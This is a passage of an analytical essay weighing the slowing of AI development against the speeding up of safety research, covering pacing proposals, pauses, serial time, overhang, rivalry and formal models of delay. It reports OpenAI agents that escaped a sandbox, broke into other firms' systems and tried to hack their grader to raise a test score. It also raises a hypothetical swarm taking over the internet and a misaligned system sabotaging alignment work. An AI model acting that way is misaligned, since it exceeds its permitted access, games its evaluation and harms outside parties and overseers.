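# Slowing AI Development or Speeding Up Safety Research: The Trade-offs

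## The choice between slowing AI and advancing safety research

Governments and companies can reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by slowing its development, or researchers can work on making it safe while companies keep building it. Many people who take the risks seriously want some of both but disagree about how much of each. The disagreement became practical in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, took steps to pause training after their models had taken unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

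An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, as opposed to whether it does what people want. Safety research is work on aligning, understanding, testing and securing AI systems. Alignment means making a system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Compute is the computing power developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models. It matters to both sides of the choice because the same chips can train a stronger model or run safety experiments.

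The central worry is that people could lose control of AI systems. Developers can test how a model behaves today, but they have no reliable test for how a much more capable successor will behave when more is at stake, and people might be unable to correct a system that outthinks them. Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could also shorten the time available for catching mistakes. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In a small example of the problem, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score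 on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Four options

Under the parallel approach, companies, governments and donors expand safety research while capabilities advance at full speed. Its main practical advantage is that rivals do not have to agree on anything, but it succeeds only if safety research keeps up with capabilities.

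Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping them. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified capability level, and sketches several ways to do it. A government could make companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. It could also forbid them to use any model for AI research until nine months after that model finished training. Companies could exploit the safety quota, because most projects mix safety and capabilities research and a regulator would struggle to tell the two apart. The group therefore proposes compulsory publication, so that a company that did capabilities work under the safety quota would pay the whole cost and have to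 share the results with its competitors.

A pause halts some or all capability development, for a set time or until a condition is met. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a conditional pause. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The effect of such a prohibition would depend heavily on who judges whether these conditions are met, and how strictly.

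An indefinite halt has no planned restart. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses "red-lighting" for stopping dangerous work and "green-lighting" for approving further steps once they are safe enough. An indefinite halt is red-lighting alone. Some supporters do have a plan for the time it would provide. According to Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. Carlsmith doubts that any coalition could maintain a halt for decades. Inspectors can find a data centre, but people can develop better algorithms without such a conspicuous building, and each improvement lets any chips outside the coalition's control do more.

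These options overlap. A pause becomes an indefinite halt if nobody can meet its condition, and a strict enough pacing rule amounts to a pause. Carlsmith prefers an intermediate option. He favors a standing system of checks, with a new decision at each level of capability, instead of one big stop followed by an unrestrained race.

### Substitutes or complements

Slowing AI and doing safety research can be substitutes or complements, depending on how much of the safety problem remains. They are substitutes when each lowers risk on its own, so more of one reduces the need for the other, and complements when each makes the other more valuable.

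In a toy model, faster safety research can make delay either more or less valuable. Suppose safety progress equals a yearly rate of research, *r*, multiplied by the years available, *t*, and that the remaining risk is the starting risk times e^(−*rt*). If either *r* or *t* is zero, the risk doesn't fall. If *r* is 0.1 and two years are already available, a third year removes about 8% of the starting risk. Doubling the research rate raises that to about 12%, so faster research makes the extra year more valuable. If ten years are already available, an eleventh removes 3.5% of the starting risk at the lower rate but only 2.5% at the higher one, because faster research has left less risk to remove. Faster research begins to reduce the value of extra time when *rt* passes 1, at which point about 63% of the starting risk is gone.

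On these assumptions, someone who thinks most of the alignment problem remains unsolved has reason to want both measures, while someone who thinks it is nearly solved can treat them as alternatives. The calculation leaves out a great deal, most importantly that the rate of research may depend on how capable the available models are. If researchers need advanced models to study, or to help with the work, a slowdown could lower *r* while raising *t*.

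Carlsmith's framework adds a third element to the pair. It has three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

Safety research alone does not create the ability to slow AI development, and that ability is of limited use to people who cannot tell when to start or stop using it. Carlsmith puts most weight on having the option to slow down ("building the brakes"), which a person can support while undecided about whether to use it now.

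Slowing AI and advancing safety research also compete for people, money and political attention. Some advocates of a halt conclude that the safety community should largely give up technical alignment work. Carlsmith disagrees, arguing that technical work could make the difference in many plausible futures, with or without a slowdown. Dropping it makes sense only for someone highly confident that nothing short of a decades-long ban can save humanity.

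### From protective technology to pacing

Differential technological development, an older idea in this debate, means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. For AI, it favours shifting money and talent towards understanding systems before scaling them up. It does not require banning anything, which may be why it was respectable among AI safety researchers at a time when an outright slowdown was not.

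In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which uses "slowing down" to cover a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort from riskier to less risky work, and a halt to categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. The second of these is differential development. A researcher who moves from capabilities to safety slows AI development a little and speeds up safety research a little, so the two options overlap.

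Grace took no firm view on whether anyone should slow AI, but considered a "strong 'probably'" the sensible first guess. Grace objected to a double standard among people in the field, who would spend a decade and a half trying to design a superhumanly powerful and perfectly benevolent machine, yet dismiss coordination between laboratories as too ambitious. The reasons Grace collected from them were that cautious American developers would slow down and leave the race to reckless ones, that coordinating the whole world was hopeless, and that campaigning for delay would alienate friends in the AI companies whose goodwill mattered for safety.

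Part of the reply was historical evidence that societies fairly often hold back valuable technologies. Grace's examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning, which countries have barely pursued even without an explicit agreement. These cases are good evidence against the claim that every lucrative technology is inevitable, but weaker evidence about AI, where the money and military interest are unusually large. That objection doesn't affect Grace's other point, that people tend to treat a temporary delay as worthless when in practice it has a finite value that somebody could try to estimate.

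The idea reached a mass audience three months later, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Fortune (2023) reported that BCS, Britain's Chartered Institute for IT, called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), AI ethics researchers objected that talk of doom helped technology firms and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Some also pointed out that executives who signed such letters had the power to stop by themselves. That criticism applies much better to the *Statement on AI Risk*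 than to the pause letter, which most of those executives had declined to sign.

The next large letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, who published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that this work was needed because competition makes companies and countries unwilling to slow down alone.

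The letter asked for little, which helps explain who signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the letter. A count that used LinkedIn figures for company size estimated that only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while a colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Soares thought the letter understated the danger, because a phrase like "emerging risks" lets the public think of hacking incidents while signatories think of extinction.

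The letter is an example of anticipatory planning, which means acting on a risk before it has done serious harm. A reactive response, such as the late one to climate change, means acting after harm or clear warning signs and learning from them. The two overlapped in July 2026 because the break-in at Hugging Face was a warning sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because it might give China an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

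### What the public and researchers want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the AP-NORC research centre, summarises the newest national poll, which surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. In the poll, 64% said that AI in the United States is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say too quickly (76%) than Republicans (54%).

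| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026 | 71% | – | – |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |

The YouGov figure comes from Çelebi (2026), *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*. The February numbers come from the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), in which another 16% were unsure. Comparisons between pollsters are rough, but the February and September results are close, which suggests that the public had made up its mind before the summer's incidents.

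Believing that AI is moving too fast does not imply support for a particular remedy, and poll results on remedies depend heavily on wording. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove safety. The institute campaigns for such measures, but its figure for a pause is in line with a later result from the polling firm Data for Progress. In September 2026, that firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and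 ban superintelligence permanently, and 68% were in favour and 25% against, according to the news site Common Dreams. Respondents gave a single answer for the whole bill, so the poll does not show how much support the ban would have had alone. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These results are compatible if people understand "pause" to mean a temporary delay.

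AI researchers are much more divided, and the evidence on them is older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appears to be the latest broad survey to ask them about pace. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues took part. Respondents chose from a scale running from "much slower" to "much faster". The Decoder reported that 27% favoured the current pace, while roughly 35% wanted slower progress and roughly 35% wanted faster. 15.6% wanted much faster progress, three times the share who wanted it much slower. AI has changed rapidly in the three years since, so these results are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

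Later studies bear on the question less directly. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In a separate British survey, 57% of the public agreed. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk when asked for their single greatest worry. That figure leaves out researchers who take existential risk seriously but worry more about something else, and fewer than one in twelve of the people contacted responded. By contrast, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The sample was small and made up of people working close to the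 frontier of AI, and the academics in it were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

Few experts seem to think safety work slows progress. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 17% of the experts surveyed agreed that it "often slows progress and wastes time", though this statement unhelpfully combines two claims. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

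Hardly any of these surveys distinguish between a slowdown that everyone joins and one that a single country or company makes alone. One exception is *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, an informal vote on an internet forum. Its self-selected participants gave their strongest support to pausing AI now if the pause were global, and almost none to pausing unilaterally.

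## Arguments about whether safety research needs more time

The argument for slowing AI depends on the claim that some safety research takes time that money and staff cannot replace. Critics reply that safety researchers learn most from capable models, that a slowdown would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later, that less careful rivals would take the lead, or that development might never restart. Some of these objections weaken others, so a critic cannot simply add them together.

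### Serial time

Serial time is the calendar time a research problem needs because its steps must be done in order, however many people work on it. Soares (2022), in *a note about differential technological development*, used the idea against researchers who defended work that advances capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment even more. His premise is that some alignment problems consist of long chains of dependent steps, which extra people hardly shorten. Faster capability progress leaves researchers less time to finish them. On this view, a project can produce plenty of useful alignment work and still do more harm than good, because it uses up calendar time that the slowest problems need.

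Soares illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose it takes 1,000 person-years to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers can do 900 of those years in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, the project fails, even if the work that sped it up also completed all 900 parallel years.

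Soares regards observing the behaviour of existing systems as mostly parallel work, since many people can do it at once, and theoretical work as more serial, because it depends on somebody finding the right concepts. In mathematics and physics, a field has often had to train a new generation in a half-right framework before anyone could see how to replace it. Soares also thinks that leading alignment researchers rarely speed one another up, because each new one tends to pursue a different direction.

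This toy model gives surprisingly little support to short slowdowns. If the longest chain takes 25 years and AGI is two years away, a one-year pause achieves nothing on that chain, because extra time matters only if it lets researchers finish the last step. Uncertainty weakens this result. Someone who thinks the longest chain is equally likely to take any length of time from zero to 30 years should expect each extra year to raise the chance of success by about 3.3 percentage points, wherever in that range the deadline falls. But someone confident that the chains are long should want a halt of decades, as Soares does, and someone who wants a pause of only a year or two has to argue that the chains are short or justify the pause some other way.

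One commenter replied that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up a lot when governments assign many more people to it, as they do in wartime. Another participant answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because engineers would have nothing definite to build until somebody worked out how to do it in principle. After that, many engineers could help.

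A better reply is that researchers don't need a complete theory in advance. They could align today's systems well enough to get their help in aligning the next ones, and repeat the process as capabilities grow, which a commenter on Soares's note called "alignment escape velocity." AI systems that do research might also shorten the chains of sequential work. Human scientists take years to learn a field and sometimes abandon its mistakes only when a new generation takes over, and AI systems need not have either delay. Experiments would still take as long as the training runs they depend on.

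This reply weakens the serial-time argument without removing it. The method works only while alignment stays ahead of capabilities, and the same commenter expected this to require coordination in practice to avoid building AI more powerful than people know how to align. Carlsmith similarly argues that automated alignment research helps greatly because human researchers are scarce and slow, but that even if AI systems do most of the work, the time they have still matters. The relevant delay may then be months or a few years instead of decades.

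### Dependence on capable models

Many dangerous behaviours appear only in capable systems, and researchers struggle to develop or test remedies for behaviour they cannot observe. If so, time before such systems exist is less useful to them, and stopping development too early wastes it. Some safety research also becomes easier as models improve. A participant in the discussion of Soares's note gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. People can make little sense of the visual patterns that small networks learn from images of handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret those in larger networks trained on varied photographs.

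Anthropic's chief executive makes the most prominent recent version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models offer abundant evidence about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Amodei believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

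Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that investing in safety was no longer enough without also pacing AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

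Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so that somebody can verify what the companies promise.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

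Safety research's dependence on models is an argument for slowing development late, and Amodei uses it that way. It explains why someone might want development to continue until models are informative, but not why it should continue after that if the next models may be dangerous. Its weakness is that it has no stopping point. The next model will nearly always be a better guide to its successor than the current one is, so a company could use the same reasoning every year to put off slowing down. To prevent this, somebody has to say in advance which capabilities are enough. Amodei's list of what the models of 2023 lacked would have made a reasonable test, but it is applied in hindsight.

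The claim about 2023 also covers only research on models. Theoretical and political work moves slowly, so theorists of the kind Soares has in mind could have used the time, as could officials working out how to verify a treaty. But a six-month pause in 2023 would mostly have delayed every later model by six months without changing the intervals between them, so it would not have given anyone more time with the models of 2026.

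Amodei has a stake in this debate. Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts that the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to every company would tend to preserve the leader's position. That is a good reason to be wary of letting Amodei design the rules. But it is weak evidence against the claim that researchers learn more from current models than they did from old ones, and people outside the company can check that claim.

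### Why late time may be worth more than early time

Some people in the field call the last stretch before dangerous systems arrive "crunch time" and think a month of it is worth several months today. The models available then will most closely resemble the dangerous ones and will be able to do more of the safety research. If AI assistance makes researchers five times as productive in the final year, they can do as much parallel work in one month of that year as in five months before it. Companies and governments may also accept more expensive precautions once they can see the danger in a working system.

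In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) builds a fallback plan on this idea. He would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If nobody can arrange one, he thinks the companies that take alignment seriously should pause together at the last moment, when they are close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They should then use their whole lead over less careful rivals for alignment research. A company with a six-month lead can use it only once, for six months of research, and if it stops today, it will spend those months studying weaker models. Alexander is arguing against "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that companies should stop at once even if the race continues without them.

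Alexander calls the fallback plan dangerous, with good reason. Nobody knows exactly when the last safe moment will be. If dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next twelve months, a company that waits six months before slowing has a 50% chance of being too late. The plan also relies on advanced systems to help with alignment before anyone knows whether those systems are aligned, and a capable, misaligned system could sabotage the research. Competition is likely to be fiercest when the plan requires companies to stop.

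Governments also cannot set up inspections or negotiate a treaty in the last few weeks. Someone who wants to slow down late therefore has strong reason to prepare early, by agreeing on tests, giving inspectors access and deciding who can order a halt. Early preparation matters less to someone who expects alignment to be easy, but it requires giving up far less than an early pause would.

### Overhang

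An overhang consists of unused inputs, such as chips, that accumulate during a slowdown and could allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the problem in response to Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI. The argument depends on hardware and algorithms continuing to improve during the slowdown, and on developers being able to exploit those improvements all at once afterward. Shah concluded that slowing down could make it easier for a future misaligned system to take over.

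The force of this objection depends on how much more a late month is worth than an early one. Suppose that dangerous AI is 36 months away and that the last 12 of those months are crunch time. A two-year pause now, followed by rapid catching up, might delay dangerous AI by only 12 months and shorten crunch time to six. Researchers would then have 42 early months and six late ones, instead of 24 and 12. This is a net gain only if a late month is worth less than three early months. A pause during crunch time would avoid this trade because researchers would spend the paused months with the near-dangerous models, but the rapid catching up afterwards could lead straight to dangerous ones.

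*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2023, examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for historical examples of such jumps. It found no good example of a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid growth that better inputs made possible.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to more urgent work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the earlier trend. Progress in fibre-optic cables recovered more completely after a pause, but that pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cable needed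 three simultaneous design changes. Industry improved greatly during America's prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, which made it a promising case, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.

This is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. Most of the graphs contain no pause with an outside cause, so they cannot show what happens after one. The relevant cases are the few in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and the stop then ended. The land speed record is one of those cases, and it showed catch-up growth.

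AI Impacts' explanations for the lack of examples are more useful, although it labels them speculative. Temporary bans often become permanent or lead to stricter rules. Investors move their money elsewhere, and skilled people change careers and are slow to return. Pausing a technology also reduces demand for its inputs, so the inputs improve more slowly. AI accounts for a large share of the market for advanced chips, whereas racing cars accounted for almost none of the market for jet engines. A forum post, *yams s shortform*, argues that AI has sped up chip manufacture so much that the overhang argument has become almost indefensible.

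That is a good reply to fears about a complete halt, because a halt would cut orders for chips. It is a weaker reply to fears about pacing. If companies can go on selling access to existing models, they will keep buying chips, which they could later switch to training. They would also accumulate better algorithms, which are hard to police. A pacing rule would therefore need to lift its limits gradually, so that companies could not use all their accumulated chips and algorithms at once.

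### Rivals

The argument from rivalry is that if a careful developer slows down, less careful ones will carry on, and the developer in the lead has the most influence over how safely people build and use powerful AI. On this view, a careful developer makes the world more dangerous by slowing down. People make this argument about both companies and countries.

Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, that companies need a lead and some market power to afford safety measures such as extra monitoring and delays. In Decker's view, if the leading companies paused now, trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Shah added that restraint tends to fall on the wrong firms. If the public demanded limits on companies building AGI, for example, the limits might bind companies with AGI safety teams and miss those that claim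 only to be making powerful tools. Regulators could reduce that problem by basing the limits on compute or tested capabilities rather than on what a company calls its product.

A company can also limit what it loses by stopping first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a reply to Alexander, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a pause that ends if it does not cause others to pause. The company would announce that it had stopped capability research, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment and product work. Irving thinks Alexander's case against stopping alone fails against this version. He also does not think it would always be easier to get companies to promise a pause on condition that others pause too than a pause alone, because such a promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do.

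Grace's 2022 essay used a two-player game to show when racing makes sense. Each player chooses whether to build, and loses one unit by building. If only one builds and nothing goes wrong, the builder takes ten units from the other. Any building also has a probability *p* of destroying everything, in which case both players lose ten units.

- Against a player who holds back, building yields 9 − 20*p* on average and holding back yields zero. Building pays only if *p* is below 45%.
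- Against a player who builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10. Building pays as long as *p* is below 90%.

When *p* is between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other. Grace worked through the 50% case and stressed that the payoffs were invented. The loss from human extinction would surely be more than ten times the cost of building AI. If catastrophe means a loss of 100 units, racing against a player who holds back is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 8%, while the 90% threshold does not change. So over a very wide range of risk, mutual restraint is stable if both sides can verify it, and a mutual race is stable if they cannot.

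In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and Amodei believes people can build it safely. Amodei still wants to slow AI development now, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Amodei also says the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

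Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, answered the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland reads Amodei as implying, though never saying, that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems speeding up the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so very low risk probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down as well.

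The size of the American lead over China matters a great deal to whether the United States can slow down without falling behind. In an exchange on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), a forum user cited the research group Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162, a level that an American model first exceeded on 23 April. Abu Baker argues that the United States could therefore slow down for a month or so and keep its lead, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could arrange this among themselves.

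A six-month lead allows at most six months of delay, however much developers slow down. If Chinese developers keep their present pace and American developers drop to half speed, China catches up after 12 months, when the Americans are six months behind their original schedule. If the Americans slow by only a quarter, China takes 24 months to catch up, but the total delay is still six months. Amodei's "extra year or two" is more than that. The United States could gain that much time without losing its lead only if export controls widened the gap, Chinese developers slowed down because they depend on copying American models, or China agreed to slow down too.

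This supports Lifland's view of what a long slowdown requires, but doesn't settle whether researchers need a long one. An agreement would also have drawbacks. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power, or unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. If an international body had to approve further development as well as enforce a halt, participating countries might have to share sensitive algorithms with it and with one another. Grace, however, pointed out in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so.

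### Restarting after a pause

Other critics fear that a pause would not end. They argue that AI progress depends on enormous investment, that investors pay only while they expect rapid growth, and that a pause would destroy that expectation. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) treats investment and Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, as the only two fundamental forces behind AI progress. Investors are easily frightened, wolajacy argues, as they were during the recent crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

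Grace (2026) had rejected the general worry 20 days earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me*. Grace considers the risk of an extremely long halt low and compares people who fear it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. Grace argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and suspects that those who worry are too reluctant to leave the decision to a later society. The essay also argues that regulating AI too much matters far less than regulating it too little, because badly designed rules usually cause unintended delay, which does little harm by comparison.

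wolajacy's mechanism leads to a long delay, but hardly to a permanent one. If investment fell to a tenth of its former level and the cost of compute halved every two years, developers could afford as much compute as before in a little under seven years. That would take longer if chip progress slowed as well, as it might without demand from AI. Seven years or more would be a serious cost to people who are waiting for medical advances, but a cost of that kind is one that people can weigh against the reduction in risk. The form of the slowdown matters too, because companies that can still sell their existing models would keep much of their revenue.

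Grace's reply also has a weakness, because the 2022 essay's examples of restraint, such as nuclear energy and human cloning, show that restraint can last. According to AI Impacts, bans can outlast their end dates because the coalition behind a ban usually still exists when it is due to end, while the industry that would oppose an extension has less money and influence than before. A law could counter this by ending the pause on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it, though advocates of a conditional pause would object that the danger may not have passed by then.

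The restart argument also conflicts with the argument from overhang. Capabilities can surge after a pause only if investors and engineers return in large numbers, and in an AI winter they stay away. A critic of pauses who is unsure which would happen can assign some probability to each outcome, but should not give both arguments full weight, because evidence that makes one outcome more likely makes the other less likely.

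### The factual disputes

People who agree that extra time is worth more late in AI development than early can still disagree about how late it is now. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) estimates that without a slowdown, superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028. The estimate draws on an assessment of how much AI had sped up research inside Anthropic, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Jurkovic concludes that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during the rapid progress that follows, avoiding catastrophe may well require aggressive pacing or a pause within the next 6–12 months. Decker, by contrast, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Both could accept Amodei's reasoning about when to slow down and still disagree about what companies should do in 2027.

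That disagreement is partly due to the forecasts being about different dangers. Amodei's 6–12 months refers to a swarm that could take over the internet, and Decker's three years refers to human extinction, so both forecasts could be right. A government that wanted to prevent such a swarm would have to act much sooner than one concerned only with extinction.

The amount of work remaining is harder to establish. Amodei expects a year or two to reduce the risk greatly, while Lifland expects that very low risk would take many years. These estimates are closer than they sound because they concern different levels of risk. If a year of work cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, that would be a great reduction, but few people would accept a 5% chance from any other technology. To find out whose estimate is more accurate, researchers would need to know whether alignment methods that work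 on current models keep working on much more capable ones, and how many of the remaining problems they can divide among many people or AI systems. Experiments on successive models can partly answer these questions, but not for models that don't exist yet.

People also disagree about how others would respond to a slowdown. They do not know whether rival companies would follow a leader that paused, whether China would negotiate, or how far chip production would fall. Irving's conditional pause and Lifland's pause for negotiations would both test some of this, since each includes a plan to resume if others keep racing. But pausing would use up part of the United States' lead of about six months, so the pause would have to be short unless China slowed down too.

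## Formal models of when to slow down

How long a slowdown should last depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk and how much is lost with each year of waiting. Economists and philosophers have combined the two in formal models. Nobody has good measurements of either quantity, so the results are not forecasts. The models are useful mainly for showing which assumptions change the answer, and several of those assumptions have little to do with AI.

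### An illustration

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that launching a dangerous AI system today would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, that safety research lowers this risk at a rate *k*, and that each year of delay is as bad as half a percentage point of extra risk. After *T* years of delay, the total loss is

*p*₀e^(−*kT*) + *cT*

where *p*₀ = 0.10 and *c* = 0.005. Waiting longer makes sense as long as it removes more risk than it costs. The best delay is therefore (1/*k*) ln(*p*₀*k*/*c*), or zero if *p*₀*k* is no greater than *c*.

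| Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 10% |
| 0.136 | 7.4 years | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 years | 1% |
| 1 | 3.0 years | 0.5% |

The best delay is longest when *k* is 0.136, where research cuts the remaining risk by about 13% a year. As in the toy model of substitutes and complements, which left out the downsides of waiting, better research first strengthens the case for delay and then weakens it. A funder who doubled *k* from 0.05 to 0.10 would raise the best delay from zero to about seven years.

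The rate *k* may also rise as models become more capable, and a pause that holds capability constant holds *k* constant too. If *k* is 0.04 today, pausing now does more harm than good, but if *k* reaches 0.5 once better models exist, a pause of 4.6 years becomes worthwhile. In that case, developers should continue now and pause later. This conclusion fails if merely having the later models around is dangerous. Suppose that keeping them in use adds 4.5 percentage points of risk a year. The total harm from waiting is then 5 points a year, which is exactly what the research removes at first, so the best pause is again zero.

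### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work out the harm done by delaying superintelligence from the number of people who die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might save many of them by curing disease and ageing. Bostrom compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive.

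In the simplest version, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they have 40 years left on average. With it, their annual risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

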